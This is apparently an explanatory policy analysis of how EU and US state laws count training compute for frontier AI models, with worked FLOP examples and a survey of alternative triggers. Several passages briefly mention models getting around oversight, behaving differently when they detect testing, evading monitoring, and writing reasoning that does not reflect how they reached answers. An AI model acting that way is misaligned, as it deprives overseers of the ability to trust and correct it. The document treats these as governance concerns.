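In the Commission's example of the rule on generated text, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. Where a state law doesn't mention generated text, a regulator could argue that generating training text is part of the original training run, and a developer could argue that it's a separate job.

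A provider can calculate the total by any method that is accurate to within 30%, and the Commission describes two. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other works from the model's design, and for dense models the formula is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The Commission's version of that formula uses total parameters, so it would overstate the computing used to train a mixture-of-experts model. For the conjectured 2026 model with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters, the result would be almost eight times too high.

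### Who is covered and what they must do

The EU's rules apply to any company that supplies a model there, wherever it is based and however small its revenue. Once a provider knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the weights openly doesn't remove these duties.

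The EU presumes that a model above its computing threshold is among the most advanced. The provider can argue that it isn't, but can't cite its safeguards as grounds for exemption, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

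The states place some duties on every developer of a model above 10^26 operations and additional duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (large developers) | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Public report with each new model | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2027 |
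| Serious incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration (large developers) | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit (large developers) | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Large developers that break the rules in New York or Illinois face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

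### Models used only inside the company

The state laws cover models that a developer never releases. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it arranges another schedule. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York and Illinois exempt the summaries from public-records requests, so outside analysts won't see them.

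The public report, by contrast, is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, which the New York and Illinois laws define as making it available to a third party. The first version of New York's law also counted a developer's own use as deployment, so it would have required a safety protocol before a company used a model internally. Illinois's law has a further gap, because the duty to send summaries has no delayed start but the framework for assessing internal risks isn't due until 2028. A developer that makes no assessment in 2027 may have nothing to summarise.

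EU law is less clear about internal use. Its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. But the Commission says a model also counts as on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The duties probably wouldn't cover a model that only helps researchers run experiments. They might cover a teacher model that a company uses in-house to produce the smaller model it sells, since the company couldn't make the product without it.

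### Text written during training

Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, and the computing used to generate it counts toward the threshold, even though generating the same text for a customer wouldn't count. The Commission's list doesn't name reinforcement learning, but the general rule plainly covers it. The model's attempts during training are also private generated text, so a provider has to count the computing used to write them as well as the computing used to learn from them.

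Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its first training run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then has it make 300 million attempts at tasks, averaging 10,000 tokens each, or 3 trillion tokens in total. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes 6.

| Stage | FLOP |
|---|---|
| First training run | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Learning from the attempts | 1.8 × 10^24 |
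| Writing the attempts | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.04 × 10^25 |

Without the computing used to write attempts, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. Writing's share also grows when the developer discards attempts. If the model learned from only a quarter of them, writing would account for more than half of the computing in reinforcement learning.

The Commission excludes the computing used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the computing used to score attempts with it. Under the general rule, that scoring should count. A reward model as large as the main model would add another 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP if it read every attempt once.

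Chip time is a poor guide to this part of the count because the chips spend much of it waiting for memory. If 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU threshold without any other training. Suppose instead that they reach 40% only while learning, which takes a fifth of the time, and spend the rest generating text. Generating text takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it, so the total would be about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who assumed the usual training speed throughout would overestimate the total almost fourfold.

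A developer might also train a new model on its customers' conversations with an old one. Those conversations are private text that a model generated, so some of the computing used to serve customers could count toward the new model's total under the Commission's rule. The guidelines don't address this case.

### A model far above both lines

The earlier size estimate for Claude Mythos 5 assumed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, which is 130 times the EU threshold and 13 times the state threshold. That figure is conjecture, but the model would be above both thresholds even if the true figure were a tenth as large.

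If such a run took 90 days at a steady pace, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours and 10^26 in a week. The developer would have to notify the Commission before then, because it would know from its plans that the model would cross the threshold. New York's definition of a frontier developer similarly includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

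A developer doesn't avoid the duties by restricting access to a model this large. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it made the model available to third parties. The states make an exception if the main purpose of sharing a model is to develop or evaluate it, but Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their own software. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, California's rules on internal use would still have applied, while the EU's might not have.

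Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the same underlying model, share one training total.

### GPT-5, between the two lines

Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI relied more on post-training. That is five times the EU threshold and half the states' threshold. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began, so OpenAI didn't get the extra two years allowed for older models. The state laws weren't yet in force, and they wouldn't have required a report on GPT-5 anyway.

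The EU result is much more certain than the state one. If the estimate were 2.2 times too high, the true figure would be 2.3 × 10^25, still well above the EU threshold. If it were too low by the same factor, the true figure would be 1.1 × 10^26, and GPT-5 would be a frontier model under all three state laws.

Further training could also take the model over the state threshold, because later reinforcement learning adds to the original total. OpenAI would need to use as much computing after the release as it had used before it. A developer that keeps improving one model for years could therefore cross the threshold without starting a new large training run.

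### A small model with a large teacher

Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens come from a private teacher model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, which was trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer rejects three of the teacher's generated tokens for every one it keeps.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
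|---|---|---|---|
| The small model's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| + the teacher's accepted text | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| + the teacher's rejected text | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| + the teacher's own training | 1.3 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the EU total. Most of it comes from running the teacher, so a small model can cross the threshold even though training it took less than a fifth of that amount. Because of the 30% margin, a provider could honestly estimate the total at 9.4 × 10^24 and conclude it had nothing to report.

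Distillation can also work without generated text. The teacher processes the training text, and the small model learns to match the teacher's predictions for each token. If the teacher processed all 15 trillion tokens, this would take 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission excludes only the computing used to train the teacher, so the general rule suggests that the computing used to run it counts and that the small model is well above the EU threshold.

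Under the state laws, the small model is covered only if the teacher's training counts. A model trained from scratch on another model's text is hard to describe as a modification of that model, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. If the developer instead made the small model by cutting down the teacher's weights, the states would have good grounds to include the original training run. The Commission says that providers must count the training behind any weights they reuse.

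The first version of New York's law explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the final training run cost more than $5 million at average cloud prices, but the final law dropped this rule. Training the small model would take about 1.3 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, so the rule would have covered it if cloud companies charged more than about $4 per chip-hour on average.

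Lawyers also disagree about the EU's treatment of distillation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal blog post, says that a smaller version's total includes the computing used for the model it came from. But the Commission's list of exceptions excludes the computing used to train the teacher, the model being distilled. Another part of the guidelines treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason why models are hard to separate. A provider that distils its own model might therefore not have to add the teacher's training, but the Commission might still treat both as one model.

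The exception could also lower the count for a model like DeepSeek's V4, which learned to match several specialist models. If the specialists count as teachers, the computing used to train them is excluded, even though much of the final model's ability comes from that training.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 public models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate.

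Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The forecast depends mainly on how fast investment grows and how many developers can keep up with the leader.

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. The forecast includes only notable models that developers announce publicly, and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. Developers may have to publish many more reports than these figures suggest, because the state laws require a new one for every substantially modified version they release.

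### Figures that outsiders can't check

Epoch AI has high-precision estimates of training compute for only nine of its 33 models, and none of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For many of the rest, it estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The estimate would have placed the model above the EU threshold, when it was actually below it.

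The method can determine which side of the state threshold a model falls on. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's estimate on this list is 6.4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, whereas the essay on pre-training discussed earlier assumed about 2.5 × 10^26, which is well above it.

Public estimates may also leave out computing that the law counts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that they usually include only the final pre-training run. This mattered little when post-training took about 1% as much computing as pre-training, but the omitted computing can now be a large part of the legal total.

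The Commission can get better figures from developers, because a provider's notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The state laws don't list training compute as part of either the public report or the registration statement. But New York's office and Illinois's agency can both ask for more information in the registration statement. Either could request separate figures for the first training run, reinforcement learning, generated text and any teacher model, and then calculate the total under each reading of the law.

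Even the developer may not know every figure needed for the count. Under the EU rules, a company that trains on text bought from a competitor's model has to count the computing used to generate that text, but the competitor is unlikely to reveal how many active parameters its model has. If the company's guesses range from 100 billion to a trillion, its estimates for that part of the total could differ tenfold.

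### Where one model ends and the next begins

The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, and counts everything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. The version number of Fable 5.2 doesn't show whether Anthropic made it by training Fable 5 further or began with a new pre-training run. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 further, the two are one model under the EU rules, and the added computing counts toward the same total. If it began with a new pre-training run, the count starts again.

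The Commission uses a different test when another company modifies the model. That company normally becomes a provider only if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company could use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before taking on a provider's duties. If the company couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model above the EU's 10^25 threshold would be a third of that threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

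The states set no such fraction. If a start-up lightly fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the resulting model is above the line, because the count includes the original run. New York's definition depends on how much computing the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", so it probably excludes the start-up. Illinois's wording is less clear. An Illinois General Assembly amendment would have made outsiders responsible for their own modified versions if those versions met the definition of a frontier model, and relieved the original developer of responsibility for them. The final text doesn't include that rule, so the Illinois agency may have to decide whether the start-up is a frontier developer.

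## Judging whether a compute threshold still works, and what could be added

A compute threshold serves as a cheap first filter. Regulators can't test every new model in depth, so they use a number that developers know before release to pick out the few that deserve closer scrutiny. If the filter flags a harmless model, later tests can clear it. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody may look again, so misses matter more than false alarms. Four questions help to judge a threshold, or anything that might replace it:

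- Can the developer measure it before release?
- Does it still work when better results come from longer reasoning instead of bigger models?
- Does it cover models that a company uses only internally?
- How many harmless models does it catch?

Existing thresholds do well on the first question because developers plan large training runs in advance. They also do well on the last, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only two models with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Whether thresholds cover internal models depends on how each law defines its duties. Most of the dispute is about the second question.

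OpenAI's models show why. The estimates used earlier put GPT-4's pre-training at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5's training at 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 is far more capable, but both models are above the EU threshold and below the states' threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's own measurements that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's best scores on its index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

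### Ord's argument that reasoning can replace training

In an essay that Forethought published in February 2025, Toby Ord argued that longer reasoning could break the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. Ord's rule of thumb converts inference into an equivalent amount of pre-training:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

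Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU and state thresholds, and then lets it use 10,000 times the normal amount of inference compute. This increase of four orders of magnitude improves performance as much as 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training, so the model performs as if it had been trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27. Either figure is above the states' threshold, but the compute that counts legally is still 10^24 FLOP.

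Whether this is practical depends on the number of questions. By the earlier estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 37 billion active parameters. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, a boosted answer takes 10 million, which requires 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP, not counting attention. A service answering a billion questions a day this way would use as much compute in two days as it takes to train a 10^27 FLOP model. But someone with 100 important questions would need less than a ten-thousandth of the small model's training compute. At $1.20 per million tokens, roughly the rate for AISI's most expensive hacking runs, each answer would cost $12.

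A training threshold is therefore more likely to miss concentrated misuse than mass automation. Ord expected the first problem to come from people who scale up inference enormously for a few tasks. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the essay, adds that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers, and that inference scaling lets more models provide them. Using such a model widely is harder because, if each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

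Ord thought that repairing the threshold by also counting inference after release would cause serious problems, because the law would then classify how a model is used rather than the model itself. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and nobody could calculate the total before release.

In February, Ord wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but the milder October revision refers to complicating it. Ord now says that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because models with more training also benefit from longer reasoning and the most capable models will probably still take a lot of compute to train. Methods for using more inference also tend to plateau, after which extra tokens don't help.

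Ord expects developers to keep pushing that plateau back, and notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that one model can benefit from 10,000 times its normal compute.

### Ruiloba Portilla's reply

Ruiloba Portilla answered Ord in August 2026 with the analysis of released models described earlier. The two almost agree on the exchange rate, since Ruiloba Portilla's 1.4 is about the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. The corrected figure of 1.2 has a reciprocal of about 0.8.

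They disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores eventually stop rising with more tokens, and models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens. If that holds, training compute limits how much reasoning can add, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can't match one trained with 10^27 just by reasoning for longer. Ruiloba Portilla says this "slightly" undermines Ord's worry but still wants thresholds to allow for gains from inference.

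The data can't rule out Ord's example. The measured exchange involved a 14-fold difference in tokens, but his example needs a 10,000-fold difference. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, which greatly helped o1 on the AIME exam. On most benchmarks, the plateau has been moving to higher token counts, as Ord would expect.

Ansari goes further than Ord's revised essay and says that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 FLOP with enough inference. At the exchange rates above, that would take 600 to 700 times the normal inference, which is also far outside the measured range.

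Differences between tasks may help compute thresholds keep working. Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks, but in the comparison of the two gpt-oss models, longer reasoning widened the larger model's lead on the hard SciCode benchmark. Two models are too few to establish that this pattern is general, but if it is, small models are least able to catch up on the difficult tasks that worry regulators most.

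Pre-training has also picked up again since Ord wrote. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that since early 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025. Ord suspects that the sudden change comes from how OpenAI measured this, but Mowshowitz doubts that. If the change is real and comes from larger training runs, new frontier models will be far above the thresholds, and whether small models can match the old ones will matter less. If it comes from more efficient training, developers will need fewer FLOP to reach the same ability, and a fixed threshold will miss more capable models each year.

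### Inference used to train the next model

Ord treats inference during training as a separate case. A developer can have a model reason at length about mathematics or programming problems, then train the next model on the answers that a checker accepts. The developer can also repeat this process, training each new model to give the previous model's answers without the long reasoning, so that each round starts with a more capable model.

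Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself while searching many moves ahead, then learned to predict the moves its search had chosen. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated a world champion. After 40 days and about 1,160 rounds, its rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

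Go is unusually well suited to this method because every game has a clear winner. Nobody knows how well the method would work on tasks where results can't be reliably checked, and in October 2025 Ord noted that no lab had visibly made repeated rounds work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla considers this case harder to dismiss than the first because falling inference costs make training data cheaper to generate. Lower costs make the process easier to attempt, but they aren't evidence that anyone has succeeded.

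Lowering the compute threshold would do little about this case. The EU already counts the inference used in training, so a large effort of this kind would probably take the model over 10^25 FLOP. But the EU's duties generally begin when a company places the model on the market, so a developer could improve its internal models for months without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. The state laws' confidential summaries of risks from internal use provide some of this information, but they cover only what the developer has chosen to assess.

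### Hidden reasoning

*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, divides the weaknesses of current rules into three gaps.

- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can combine a training run below the threshold with enough inference to reach frontier ability.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test with a fixed inference budget doesn't reveal what the model can do with a larger one.
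- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors can't check how a model reached an answer if the developer hides its reasoning.

The decoupling gap is Ord's argument again, so its size depends on the same unsettled question about plateaus. Evaluators can reduce the staleness gap by testing with larger budgets, as the paper recommends. The opacity gap affects models of every size, and no choice of threshold would close it.

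The paper proposes that developers keep logs of the model's reasoning when it is used in regulated applications. It also warns that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its answer, which limits what an auditor can learn from the text. A regulator could still use the logs to compare the number of reasoning tokens customers use per task with the number allowed in the safety tests.

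### What evidence would settle the dispute

A direct test would compare several models that differ only in training compute. A developer could train models with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on the same kind of data, with the same post-training methods, and run each with inference budgets from normal to 10,000 times normal. The developer should test both single long attempts and many shorter ones with a checker, on tasks that include hacking and biology. Training the three models would take about 8 million H100-hours at 40% of rated speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost $16 million, which a large developer or a government could afford.

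If the 10^23 model eventually matched the normal score of the 10^25 model on most tasks, Ord's example would look realistic. If its score levelled off after ten times the normal budget, Ruiloba Portilla's reply would be much stronger. The test would need repeating as methods improve, because the point at which scores level off can change.

The answer would tell a regulator how much margin to leave. Suppose the regulator wants to catch every model that could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP and run on a normal inference budget. At Ord's exchange rate, the training-compute threshold has to drop as the largest useful amount of inference rises.

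| Largest useful increase in inference | Worth this much more training | Line needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2 × 10^25 |
| 100 times | 25 times | 4 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 times | 130 times | 8 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 times | 630 times | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The EU's existing threshold of 10^25 FLOP leaves enough margin for a tenfold increase, and even for one of about 25 times, but the states' threshold leaves none. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover gpt-oss-120b, which took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A threshold of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would also cover gpt-oss-20b, whose weights would take up only about 11 gigabytes at half a byte each.

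### Options for replacing or supplementing a threshold

No single alternative does well on all four questions.

| Trigger | Known before release? | Holds when gains come from reasoning? | Can reach internal models? | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Yes | Partly | Yes | Few at 10^26 |
| Lower line for reasoning models | Yes | Better | Yes | Many |
| Post-training compute | Yes | For gains from reinforcement learning | Yes | Many at 10^23 |
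| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes | Yes | All the minor models of a few companies |
| Measured capability | Only once the model exists | Yes, with large test budgets | Yes, if testers get access | Few |
| Scale of inference | No | Yes | Only if the company's own use counts | Many popular services |
| Perplexity | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the limit |

The column on internal models describes what a law could do if legislators wrote it that way. A company knows its compute and spending whether or not it sells a model, so triggers based on them don't depend on a release.

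### A lower line for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The lower threshold would cover the model in Ord's example. Ord acknowledges that this would make the rule more complicated and lose the clear boundary that makes thresholds useful.

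The definition would be hard to write. Many developers now offer reasoning as a setting, so the exception could soon cover most new models, and the lower threshold would then be the one that usually applies. A developer could also release a model without reasoning training and let a customer add it. If the model's weights are public, that customer may be a small company that has never dealt with a regulator.

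A lower compute threshold is easier to defend if the first requirement it triggers is light. A developer just above 10^24 FLOP might only have to report the model and its results on a short test, with the full requirements reserved for models that score well on the test.

### Limits on post-training

According to Ruiloba Portilla, the international agreement proposed by MIRI has three thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and oversight for those above 10^22, and prohibit post-training above 10^23. A country that didn't want a ban could use the post-training threshold to decide which models to test.

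Such a threshold would account for the move towards reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion active parameters, reinforcement learning took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 24 times the MIRI limit. The EU total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP adds this to the compute from the first training run, so a regulator who sees only the total can't tell how much was used to teach the model to reason.

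The amount of post-training compute is an unreliable sign of ability, though. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, a thousand times the MIRI limit, without improving the model much. Distillation, by contrast, can add a lot of ability with little compute. Training a model with 20 billion active parameters on 800 billion tokens from a stronger model takes just under 10^23 FLOP, so it would stay under the limit unless the law also counted the compute used to generate those tokens.

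Post-training may also be harder to detect from outside than a large pre-training run. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that machines need to communicate less often during reinforcement learning, so a developer can spread it over several sites. A regulator who watches only the largest data centres could miss it. This matters more for an international ban, which some developers would try to evade, than for a domestic law under which companies file reports.

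### Revenue, spending and federal proposals

Rules that apply to companies instead of models avoid much of the argument about FLOP, because a company's revenue or research spending doesn't depend on whether it improves models through size, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Such rules can also cover everything a company builds, including internal models. Ord thinks the lack of transparency about internal models may strengthen the case for this approach.

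Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford the regulatory paperwork than of whether its models are dangerous. A new company could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. A threshold based on spending on computing, including inference for the company's own research, would cover that company. It would miss a small company that distils a capable model for a few million dollars, and it would need rules to stop developers from splitting their spending among affiliates.

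The California, New York and Illinois laws already combine a compute threshold with a revenue test, and a federal law may do the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a blueprint, published by OpenAI in June 2026, that would write the substance of these laws into federal law. If Congress kept their definitions, the revenue test and the threshold of 10^26 operations would apply nationally, along with any weaknesses in that threshold.

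Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of another federal bill, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time. In any bill, an analyst should check the definition of a covered model or developer before reading the duties. A bill with strong powers to block releases may do little about reasoning models if those powers apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Letting an agency designate models on other grounds, as the EU AI Act does, would make such a bill more flexible.

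### Measured capability

A trigger based on what a model can do would match regulators' concerns most closely. Ord suggests relying more on testing models on specific tasks with large inference budgets, and notes that the EU's AI Act would allow this while California's law would not. Regulation would then cover a model that becomes dangerous through longer reasoning, no matter how little compute was used to train it.

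But somebody has to run the tests first. Testing every model thoroughly would defeat the purpose of a filter meant to be easy to apply, and a developer can't know the result while it is still planning the training run. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist expects this to become more common as models improve (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

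A more basic objection, made in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that no scale measures ability in equal units, as degrees measure temperature. Every benchmark measures something related to capability and can give a distorted picture of it. This is a serious problem for a rule that applies when a model is "20% more capable" than the last one. It is less serious for a rule about a specific ability, such as completing a simulated attack on a network, because the regulator only needs to know whether the model can do it. Regulators must still judge which abilities to include, and their list will leave out dangers nobody has thought of.

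### Duties attached to use

A law could also target inference itself. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people run models, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Cloud companies, for example, could check the identity of large customers and keep records of their use. Ansari rated the readiness of each method, and a second person checked seven of the ratings, which assume a company that cooperates. None of the twenty methods works adequately against a government that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it does. Users of open models can also remove safeguards built into the weights.

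A simple limit on total inference compute would flag popular chatbots long before it flagged the criminal group's attack in the earlier example. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters answers a billion ordinary requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each. That takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The group's 8 billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model, less than 1% of the compute for a single day's ordinary requests.

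Counting inference per customer would work better, but many heavy users, such as Meta's staff, are harmless. A cloud company would have to look at what a customer is doing to tell a software team from a group of hackers, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Attackers could also split their work across many accounts. Duties on use are therefore better for catching misuse after release than for deciding which models to examine beforehand.

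### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester records the probability that the model gave each token in a passage, based on the tokens before it. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

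Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated goal in understanding or monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage that gives one example of such a goal, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

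Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has an advantage over a FLOP count because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its models predict text better for the same amount of computing. Developers can also measure perplexity before post-training begins, and on models they never intend to release.

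Perplexity measures only pre-training, so it doesn't show what reasoning adds to a model's ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), praising OpenAI for sharing the data but identifying three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

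The second drawback is that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. The third is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and says that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. In its reply, Anthropic also said that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

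The push towards reinforcement learning is a problem for perplexity as a measure, but existing laws mostly avoid it by counting reinforcement learning in the same total as pre-training. Moving computing from one to the other doesn't lower a developer's total. The developer can still get a more capable model for the same total if each FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more ability than a FLOP of pre-training.

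Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. A model that splits the document into 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 1,500 has a loss of 0.67, which would already be below Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but developers would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

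Models could reach even a well-measured limit suddenly. In Cotra and Denain's analysis, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the range from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. Regulators who waited until a model entered the range would have little time to agree on safeguards.

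OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to any limit, and Anthropic has a particular reason to oppose one that makes its models appear closer to it. Anthropic's point about o3 is still persuasive, because the loss figures come from OpenAI and nobody disputes that o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 in most respects. Perplexity is more useful as one of several figures that developers report than as a limit on its own.

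### Measurements from inside the company

In addition to loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar measures of the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing among different uses.

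Knowing how a developer divides its computing among different uses would be especially helpful to a regulator applying a threshold. If the developer moved a large share of its chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or to running an unreleased model for its own researchers, the regulator would know that a count designed around pre-training was missing more computing than before. These measurements also cover internal models from the start.

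Public reporting may not provide enough detail. METR had more access than outsiders usually get when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence and a duty to keep it confidential would be in a better position than the public, but it would need staff who could interpret it, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

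### Combining a low line with a short test

A regulator can use different triggers for different duties. It could set a low compute threshold that triggers only a notification and a short test, then use the test results to decide which models need full evaluation. Company-wide duties could cover internal models and require the largest developers to disclose how they use their computing.

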